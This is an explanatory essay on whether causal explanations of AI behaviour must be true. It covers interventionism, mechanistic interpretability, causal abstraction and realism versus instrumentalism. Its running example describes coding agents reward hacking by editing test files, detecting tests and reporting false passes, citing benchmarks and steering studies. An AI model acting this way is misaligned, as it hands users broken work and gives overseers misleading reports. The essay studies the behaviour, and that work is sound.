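# Must causal explanations of AI behaviour be true to be useful?

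## What a causal story about an AI system is

A causal story about an AI system is an account of what produced its behaviour. Engineers, researchers and users tell such stories whenever they explain why a model did something. Most are simplified, and some are false if taken literally.

For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run programs) to fix a faulty function. The project includes tests, which are small programs that check whether the function returns the right results. The agent tries several fixes, but the tests still fail. It then changes the expected result in the test file to match what the broken function returns, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass.

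Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring procedure, including after training. The coding agent's behaviour is reward hacking in the wider sense.

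The behaviour is common enough to measure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on realistic software projects, although the instructions forbade changing the tests. On a related set, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did most of their cheating by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models also used other tricks, such as writing code that detects a test and returns the result needed to pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking in two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it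 had run in the same agent set-up.

### Four stories about one edit

One story is about training history. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of mostly human writing. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the reward usually comes from tests, because, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains, developers can build tests automatically and run them in bulk. Tests sometimes pass a wrong solution, which then earns the reward. According to this story, the model came to make edits like this one because they earned rewards in training.

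Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a later version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, and the average rise was much larger in coding settings (301%) than elsewhere (43%). So the training probably raised the rate of cheating. It is less clear whether it did so by rewarding cheats, since the models may also have generalised from honest reasoning, and some of the earlier versions could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at all.

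In a psychological story, the agent wants the tests to pass, knows that the programmer wanted something else, and edits the file anyway. Some observations in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggest this reading. After OpenAI's o3 had planned one particular cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions were fine. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

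The mechanistic story describes what happens inside the network. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which feed into later layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. For "desperate", this gave them a pattern they could look for elsewhere. In one coding transcript, the pattern grew stronger as attempts failed and faded once a hack had passed the tests. The researchers then steered the model, which means they added the pattern to its activations or subtracted it while the model worked. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with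 the pattern subtracted to about 70% with it added. On this account, repeated failure strengthened the pattern, which made the edit more likely.

Finally, the agent may give its own report. Many models write a chain of thought, text addressed to themselves, before they act. The coding agent might write, "The expected value looks wrong, so I will update the test." How far such text can be trusted is a separate question, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering a model towards desperation could increase cheating with no visible sign of emotion in the transcript.

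These stories can all be true together. Rewards in training may have shaped the activations, the activations may be what the agent's "wanting" consists in, and the chain of thought may describe that want correctly. But some of the stories can also be true while others are false, and explaining how requires a clearer idea of what makes any of them causal.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph represents each factor as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. For the coding agent, one might draw arrows from failed attempts to the desperate pattern, from the pattern to the edit, and from the edit to the test result. The arrows can be interpreted using the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

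Everything then depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a "surgical" change, one that can affect Y only by way of X. It gives four conditions:

- The intervention alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes. In the graph, every other arrow into X disappears.
- The intervention does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
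- Nothing that brings the intervention about also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- The other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X, keep the values they had.

Suppose someone makes the test file read-only to learn whether write access leads to cheating. If the agent also receives a warning that a reviewer is watching, the second condition fails. A drop in cheating might then be due to the warning, much as patients in a drug trial may recover because of a placebo effect.

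Setting a variable differs from observing it. A falling barometer reading goes with storms because low air pressure produces both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. The same could hold for the chain of thought. Let X be whether the text mentions changing the tests and Y whether the agent changes them, and suppose that an earlier internal state causes both while the text has no influence on Y. Then X helps predict Y, so P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y). But if a researcher rewrites the text, the agent is just as likely to change the tests as before, so P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y), where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed.

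Correlations alone may not settle which graph is right. Adapting an example from the encyclopedia, let X now be the number of failed attempts, Y the strength of the desperate pattern and Z the tendency to cheat, with U, V and W for everything else that matters. One model has failures acting on cheating both directly and through the pattern:

Y = aX + U  
Z = bX + cY + V

Another leaves the pattern as a mere by-product of failure:

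Y = aX + U  
Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V

The second pair of equations follows from the first by substitution, so both fit the same correlations among X, Y and Z. They differ in what happens when someone changes Y directly. In the first model, Z changes by c for every unit of change in Y, while in the second it does not change. The steering experiment attempted this intervention, and Z changed a great deal.

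Steering was an imperfect intervention. It adds to an activation without cutting it off from its usual causes, so it meets the first condition only loosely. Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge that their patterns probably still carry traces of the stories they came from, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to desperation itself.

The size of a causal effect is how much the outcome changes when X changes from one value to another against a fixed background. That size can depend heavily on the background. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The causal story "it cheats because it has no way out" therefore fits some models better than others.

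A causal graph can also include goals. Everitt, Fox and colleagues add a point for the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. In their analysis, the agent has an incentive to control the variables that lie on a path of arrows from its decision to that utility. If the coding agent's goal is a high score, the test result lies on such a path, but if its goal is a working program, editing the test file doesn't help. The psychological story therefore has consequences that can be checked, as do the other stories.

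| Story | What it cites as the cause | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | Reward for edits that beat the tests | Train two copies of a model, one with a scorer that accepts such edits and one with a scorer that rejects them |
| Psychology | The goal of making the tests pass | Arrange that edits no longer affect the result, let the agent know, and see whether it stops |
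| Mechanism | A pattern of activations | Strengthen or weaken the pattern while the agent works |
| Self-report | The reason in the chain of thought | Replace the written reason and let the agent carry on |

### Ways of departing from the truth

Few causal stories about the coding agent are complete, but a story can leave out details without saying anything false. This is called abstraction, and it is the mildest departure from the whole truth. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes in detail a training run that used 500 steps of a particular algorithm on 1,461 programming tasks. The reward combined a pass from a leaky test checker with a bonus for putting the reasoning in the required format. Saying only that the run rewarded passes from a leaky checker leaves out much of this but is still true.

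An idealisation is an assumption that the speaker knows to be false, made to simplify the account or isolate a factor. Examples would be saying that the pass was the *only* thing the run rewarded, to study its influence alone, or treating the coding agent as a perfect maximiser of its score. Everitt and colleagues analyse, in part, what an optimal agent would respond to, but real agents are not optimal. For example, many of the cheating attempts that METR examined failed.

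An approximation is a statement that is false but close to the truth. Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on one set of impossible tasks and reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The rate was lowest under a strict prompt that told the model to stop and report faulty tests. "The strict prompt stops GPT-5 from cheating" is therefore false for only one task in a hundred. The same claim about o3 is wrong, because o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks under that prompt.

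A fiction is further from the literal truth, and the person who uses it does not claim that it is true. "The agent panicked" may be one. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) similarly suggests that it may sometimes be practical to reason about models as if they felt emotions as people do, even if they do not. The same post also uses "desperate" to name a measurable pattern of activity, and in that sense the word is not a fiction. Whether such a word is a fiction therefore depends on what the speaker means by it.

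A plain error is a false claim that the speaker believes. If the coding agent edited the tests during an evaluation, "it did it because this run rewarded it" is an easy error to make. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. The behaviour is instead evidence that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over, though this inference could also be wrong.

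### Four questions to ask of a story

People often treat at least four questions as one when they ask whether a story about an AI system is "right": whether it is true, whether it explains the behaviour, whether it justifies predictions in familiar conditions, and whether anyone can work out from it what would happen under an intervention.

A causal story can be true without explaining much. "Activations in the network produced the edit" is true, but activations also produce everything else the agent does, so the statement hardly explains why the agent cheated when it could have reported the problem. Philosophers disagree about whether a story can explain without being true.

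A track record can support predictions without an explanation, as long as conditions stay the same. In METR's tests, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second collection. Predicting the second rate from the first would have been badly wrong. METR suspects that the difference was partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection. If so, someone whose causal story included the visible scoring function would have had some warning.

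Similarly, two explanations can predict an agent's behaviour equally well in familiar conditions but make different predictions under intervention. Suppose an agent has so far cheated only by editing test files. One observer says that it has a habit of editing test files, and another says that it wants the tests to pass. Both have predicted its behaviour equally well until the programmer makes the files read-only. If the agent has only the habit, it should stop cheating, but if it wants the tests to pass, it should look for another way. Zhong and colleagues ran this intervention on several models. It was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not eliminate other methods, such as writing code that recognises the test.

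Four philosophical views connect these questions differently. Realists hold that only a true story explains, and that a story's success is a sign that it is at least approximately true. Instrumentalists treat a story as a tool for prediction and hold that its literal truth does not matter. On the idealisation view, a story can explain partly through assumptions that its users know to be false. On the interpretationist view, which is specifically about beliefs and desires, the agent wants the tests to pass if we can predict its behaviour well enough by ascribing that desire to it.

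## The realist view that only a true story explains

Scientific realists trust successful theories even about things nobody can observe. Realists about explanation add factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true to count as one. Suppose someone says a coding agent edited a test file because it panicked. If nothing like panic helped cause the edit, on this view the story does not explain it, however natural it sounds and however well it predicts what the agent does next.

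### Why an explanation should be true

The philosopher Carl Hempel made truth an explicit condition of explanation in the model he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) summarises the model, in which an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. This means that the conclusion follows from the premises and all the premises are true. A general law must also hold for more than accidental reasons. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" qualifies, but "every member of this school board is bald" does not if they all just happen to be bald.

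For the coding agent, the argument might be that reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and this agent's training rewarded edits to tests, so the agent became more likely to edit tests. If the training never rewarded such edits, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument does not explain why.

Few philosophers now apply the condition so strictly. King (2025) writes in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* that much recent work requires only approximate truth, or truth in the parts of a model that matter to the explanation. A realist can therefore accept "the strict prompt stops GPT-5 from cheating" as an explanation, although it is false for one task in a hundred.

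Realists also need a reason to think that we ever find true theories. The best known is the no-miracles argument, associated with Hilary Putnam, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out step by step in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Our best scientific theories accurately predict things that nobody had observed when they were written. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be an astonishing coincidence. Approximate truth explains it without coincidence, so we should prefer that explanation and conclude that the theories are roughly true and that the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, exist. On this view, the fact that satellite navigation works is evidence for relativity.

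The argument is easy to overstate. Suppose that true theories always predict well and that false ones do so only 1% of the time. If just one theory in a thousand is true, about ten false theories will succeed for every true one, so a successful theory has only a 9% chance of being true. Ignoring how rare true theories are is the base-rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that one formal version of the argument commits it, and point to a later version by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids it. The problem matters for stories about AI systems because it is easy to invent one that fits past behaviour, so most such stories are probably false. Another objection, which instrumentalists build on, is that many successful theories later turned out to be false.

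Another argument for requiring explanations to be true is that we can tell when a pattern will break only if we know the real mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which we can believe only for reasons outside the prophecy, such as the oracle's track record. But a track record covers only past conditions. In one of their examples, ice-cream sales correlate with shark attacks. Someone who knew that hot weather causes both could work out that shark nets would reduce the attacks without affecting ice-cream sales.

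The claim that only a true story explains is too strong. If METR is right that o3 cheated more where it could see the whole scoring function, that story helps people anticipate some of the cheating on new tasks, even though it doesn't describe anything inside the network. Knowing the mechanism helps most with changes nobody has tried yet.

### Cartwright's dilemma

Nancy Cartwright's work raises a problem for the view that science explains by stating true laws. She distinguishes fundamental laws, which belong to general theories, from phenomenological laws, which describe how particular kinds of things behave. Phenomenological laws may be true of real objects, but she wrote in 1983, in a passage that King quotes, that "the fundamental laws are true only of objects in the model".

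A pendulum is an example of what she means. The textbook law for the time of one swing, T = 2π√(L/g), is exactly right only for vanishingly small swings of a point-like weight on a weightless string in a vacuum, and no such pendulum exists. The optimal agent in Everitt and colleagues' analysis is similar.

King presents the result as a dilemma. We want theories to explain, but they do not describe real events directly. Models do, but people build them with assumptions they know to be false. If explanations must be true, it is unclear which of the two can explain.

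Realists can respond by allowing only harmless falsehoods. The philosopher Ernan McMullin accepted idealisations that we can remove gradually. For example, as we add air resistance back into the pendulum model a little at a time, its predictions move towards the real pendulum's behaviour. Some idealisations in physics cannot be removed this way, because a system at the ideal limit behaves quite differently from one close to it.

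King offers a related solution, in which a simple model gets its explanatory power from a fuller one. If a full model explains an event, and we can still derive the event from an abstraction of that model, then the abstraction explains the event too. The full model shows which details make no difference and can be left out. The solution fails if nobody knows the full model, if the event cannot be derived from the full model, if the full model does not explain the event, or if the derivation from the simple model needs extra assumptions.

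Neural networks meet the first two conditions unusually well. Researchers who have a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can calculate its output for any input. The third condition is a problem, because a list of billions of multiplications hardly explains why the coding agent cheated. A realist about AI needs a story that is simpler than the weights and still true of the network.

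### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such stories. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the production of explanations that meet four conditions:

- A model-level explanation is about the network itself. It leaves out the surrounding system, such as the tools the network can use or the procedure that picks each word from its output probabilities.
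- An ontic explanation refers only to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but it fails this condition because there is no aether.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law. "The heated atoms vibrated more and moved further apart, so the rod grew longer" gives the mechanism.
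- A falsifiable explanation leads to predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

Most causal stories about AI systems do not meet all four conditions in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. "The agent wanted the tests to pass" explains the edit by its purpose, just as one might explain the heart by its function of pumping blood, so it is not causal-mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanations based on a chain of thought as explanations of the system. Even the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that the "desperate" pattern affects cheating, does not trace each step from the pattern to the edit. Stories that fall short of the definition can still have value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that it marks out a field and does not rank that field above others.

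Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their argument that such explanations exist the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that a network that generalises to new data has picked up some of the structure in the data, and that its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs. A traditional picture of machine learning instead treats the network as a black box that extrapolates from its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this implicit explanation the "ur-explanation". It accounts for the network's behaviour, over some range of inputs, in terms of the structures the network has learned. They concede that it may not always be interesting, because some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of poor rules of thumb.

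An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. More precisely, it is faithful to a model over a data distribution to the extent that, for inputs from that distribution, the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only the same outputs. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both return 5,050, so a description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second, but it is wrong about how the second computes the sum.

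Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this realism by using the no-miracles argument twice. They first argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal representations did not correspond to anything in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at layer after layer, and interventions confirm that those activations carry the information they seem to carry, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong. They suggest that an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) may meet this standard. Some other published explanations do worse, because a network's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

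They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. This fits a little uneasily with their claim that the best explanation depends on who wants it and how precise it needs to be. Both claims can be right if there is one process in the network and many useful descriptions of it. But then we need a way to tell which descriptions are true.

### Causal abstraction and the swap test

Causal abstraction is the main formal attempt to provide one. It treats both the proposed algorithm and the network as causal models, and asks whether matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the proposed algorithm is

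S = a + b  
Y = S + c

where a, b and c are the inputs, S is an intermediate result and Y is the output. A network that gives the right sums might work like this, or it might not. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold S and tests it with an interchange intervention, which swaps in an internal state from another run:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the state at the chosen place. If the proposal is right, this state represents 4 + 5 = 9.
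3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the state at that place with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. When S is set to 9 and c is still 3, the algorithm gives 12.

If the network also gives 12, the proposal passes one test. An output of 6 would suggest that the state at that place makes no difference, and 15 would suggest that it already contains the whole sum.

However, these particular inputs cannot show *which* two numbers the network added first. Suppose that it had added b and c. The recorded state would then represent 5 + 6 = 11, and adding a = 1 also gives 12. The same happens if it had added a and c. Recording the state from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

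| What the chosen place holds | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines it. For n pairs, each with an original input x and a second input x′ that supplies the swapped state,

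accuracy = (1/n) × the number of pairs for which N(x, x′) = A(x, x′)

where N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, relative to those pairs, if the accuracy is 100%.

The interchange test is stricter than probing, which trains a small model to read some quantity from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. The interchange test also has an advantage over steering, because it inserts a state that the network itself produced on a real input.

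A network may spread S across many neurons rather than keep it in one neuron or a tidy group. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses such cases. Its method learns new axes for the activations, swaps the coordinates along some of them, and converts the result back into ordinary activations. The conversion between activations and the new coordinates is called an alignment map.

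*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies such tests to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It compares five hypotheses for each layer: that the network has added no numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. The paper proposes combining several algorithms that are each only partly faithful to the network, so the true story may be a mixture of simple ones.

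### One network, thousands of explanations

The tests used in mechanistic interpretability often accept explanations that contradict each other, although a test of truth should reject false ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

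A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and then combine the answers. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

The researchers followed two common strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interprets its neurons. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, which had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as sets of logic gates. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where the algorithm passes the interchange test. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

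Other networks also had multiple explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation under the second strategy, and none did under the first. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

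Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to. The circuit test removes the rest of the network and checks whether the remaining part still works. Many parts can pass, since one part being sufficient doesn't prevent another from being sufficient too. A realist can accept that all 85 circuits are sufficient and deny only that any one of them is *the* circuit.

The interpretations are harder to reconcile. A neuron might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if we set the threshold at 0.7, it computes AND. Perhaps it really computes a graded sum, and neither label is quite right. That would preserve realism but sacrifice the simple logic-gate explanation.

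It is uncertain how far these results extend to large language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, and language models learn many more. They answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. The problem has already appeared in ordinary research. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two published analyses of the same algorithmic task that both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

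### When any algorithm fits any network

A second result threatens the interchange test itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the complexity of the alignment map, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
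- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result depends on how the swap works. The swap combines coordinates from two runs, and the map then turns the combination back into activations. An unrestricted map can turn each combination into whatever activations make the network give the answer that the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

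Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm cannot have been a true story about how they solved the task.

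*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the "triviality" arguments of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that almost any physical object runs almost any program if "running" a program is defined loosely enough. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which would count as running a word processor. The usual answer has been to set stricter conditions on how the object's states may correspond to the program's.

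### How realists reply

Realists can give the same answer about networks by restricting the alignment maps. The most common restriction is to linear maps, which can rotate the axes of the activations but cannot bend them. Linear maps gave much more sensible results in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. For the largest Pythia model they tested, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose as the model improved at the task. A complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

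But the restriction to linear maps is justified only if networks represent concepts linearly. There is good evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear maps but that they cannot formally justify the preference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

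Another possible requirement is that a map must work on inputs that were not used to train it. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the non-linear maps did badly. This requirement is promising because it assumes nothing about how networks represent information. It also fits the no-miracles argument, which relies on success with new predictions. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalises.

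Researchers could also choose between surviving explanations by their explanatory virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as properties that indicate truth. Simplicity is the most familiar. Others include unification, which is the ability to connect many observations, and fruitfulness, which is success with data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation. They also borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, this means that no small change to the explanation E would increase

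log P(data | E) − k(E)

where the first term measures how well E fits the data and k(E) measures its complexity. Suppose someone says that the coding agent has a habit of editing tests, and adds a new exception every time it does something else. Each exception improves the fit, but it also makes the story more complex. If a modest change, such as replacing the habit with the goal of passing the tests, would fit as well with fewer exceptions, then the original story is easy to vary.

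Simplicity will not settle every case. It can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can disagree. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. More fundamentally, simplicity is a guide to truth only if networks tend to use the simpler of the algorithms available to them, and a realist needs evidence that they do.

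A stricter form of the test may help more. Méloux and colleagues note that causal abstraction in its full form must account for every state of the network, whereas the usual accuracy score lets researchers ignore whatever their algorithm leaves out. Under the full form, researchers would have to show that the omitted parts make no difference. An easier option, which Méloux and colleagues also mention, is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts and controls the network well enough, but this gives up the claim that only a true story explains.

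### Are explanations of networks causal at all?

All of this assumes that a network can have causes and effects. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that, strictly speaking, it can't. A machine learning model is a mathematical function fitted to data, and when we ask why it gave some output, we want to understand the function. It is also software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification. The same model can run on many computers, and a hardware fault in one of them does not change what the model is. On this view, nothing in the model causes anything, and its output depends on its input the way a sum depends on the numbers added.

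Buijsman accepts that a chip carries out the calculation through physical, causal processes, and that changes to a model meet all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention except the mention of causation. Researchers could therefore keep using the methods in this section, but would write "depends on" instead of "causes".

The change does create a problem about the direction of explanation. We explain a model's output by its input, not the reverse, but mathematical dependence often runs both ways. Some tools, for instance, calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce a chosen output. Buijsman responds that software runs in a set order, with earlier steps affecting later ones. He adds that we can rely on the direction of causation in the computers that run it.

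Anyone who accepts this accepts much of what a realist about causes needs. The coding agent's edit was an event on a particular computer at a particular time. So is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher overwrites stored numbers and the machine then produces a different answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats causal structure as a matter of what would happen under such interventions, and by that standard running networks have it.

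Buijsman's view is more persuasive for general facts about models. One of his examples is the theorem that, except in special cases, no risk score can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. The theorem explains why developers keep facing the same trade-off, which no intervention on any particular network would remove. This kind of explanation has to be true even though it is not causal-mechanistic, because a false theorem would explain nothing.

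## The instrumentalist view that a story is a tool for prediction

Instrumentalists, who treat a theory as a tool for prediction, may use the same theories as realists. Hausman (2008), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, notes that sailors navigated by Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy for centuries after it was refuted. Realists can also use a false theory that works, even though they want theories to be true, whereas instrumentalists think a theory only needs to predict well.

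An instrumentalist can say that a coding agent "wants the tests to pass" without deciding whether the agent wants anything. If the phrase helps a programmer predict what the agent will do next, the instrumentalist would drop it only for a better way of predicting.

### Duhem and van Fraassen on what theories are for

The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out an influential version of this view in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He thought that to explain something is to show the reality beneath its appearances. Physicists could do that only by first settling what reality consists of, a question philosophers still dispute. He therefore defined a physical theory more modestly, as a set of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. For example, one formula for how light bends as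 it enters glass replaces an endless table of angles. Similarly, "it edits the tests when honest fixes fail" might summarise hundreds of transcripts of a coding agent without explaining any of them.

Some later instrumentalists went further and held that sentences about unobservable things are neither true nor false. They treated "electron" as shorthand for things people can see, such as a white streak in a cloud chamber. Few philosophers hold this view now, partly because nobody could translate the terms of real theories into descriptions of observations.

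Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which he presented in *The Scientific Image* (1980), avoids the problem by reading theories literally. "Electrons have negative charge" is true if there are electrons and they have negative charge, and false otherwise. But he holds that science aims only for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Someone who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate and can remain agnostic about its claims about unobservable things.

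This standard is demanding because it covers every observable event, including future events and events that nobody will ever look at. No track record can therefore establish that a story meets it. A story that fits ten thousand transcripts of a coding agent could still fail on the next one. Van Fraassen risks less error than a realist does, but he still has to believe more than he has evidence for.

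Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable fits neural networks awkwardly. He counts something as observable only if people could perceive it with their unaided senses, which excludes the electric charges in a chip. Yet researchers can print out every activation in a network they have access to, though not what an activation represents or whether the agent has a goal. A constructive empiricist about AI might therefore do better to believe the recorded numbers and suspend judgement about the concepts and goals that researchers infer from them.

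### Successful theories that turned out to be false

Realists infer that a successful theory is roughly true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. The pessimistic induction is the main historical argument against this inference. Many past theories were successful and still turned out to be wrong about what exists, so our own successful theories are probably wrong too. The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the best-known version in 1981. His long list of examples included the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light is a wave in the ether, a medium that fills all space.

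Realists can shorten the list by counting only theories that predicted something new, because almost any theory can fit facts that its inventors already knew. But the ether theory of light passes this test. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a French prize competition. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago then did the experiment and found the spot.

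A better reply is that the parts of a theory responsible for its success usually survive. Fresnel also derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and transmits. Physicists still use these equations, which can be derived from the later theory of electromagnetism without assuming an ether. Fresnel's success depended on light behaving as a wave with certain mathematical properties, and he was right about that. On this view, we should believe only the parts of a theory that are responsible for its success.

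It is hard to know which parts of a theory are responsible for its success before a better theory arrives. James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the theory of electromagnetism, was confident that light needed a medium. He considered this medium, the ether, essential because he could not see how waves could exist with nothing to carry them. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, objects that realists identify the successful parts of past theories with hindsight. If scientists at the time could not identify them, we have little reason to trust our own judgement about current theories.

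It would be wrong to conclude that the reply is useless, though, since experiments can sometimes separate the parts.

When researchers added the "desperate" pattern to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model cheated more. A later theory might describe the pattern quite differently, without the word "desperate", but it would still have to account for the increase in cheating, much as electromagnetism had to account for Fresnel's equations.

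In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford himself argues from the history of science that many of our fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals. This works only if the true theory is among the candidates, and historically it often wasn't. In the eighteenth century, the evidence for Newton's theory of gravity supported Einstein's about equally well, but nobody had thought of Einstein's.

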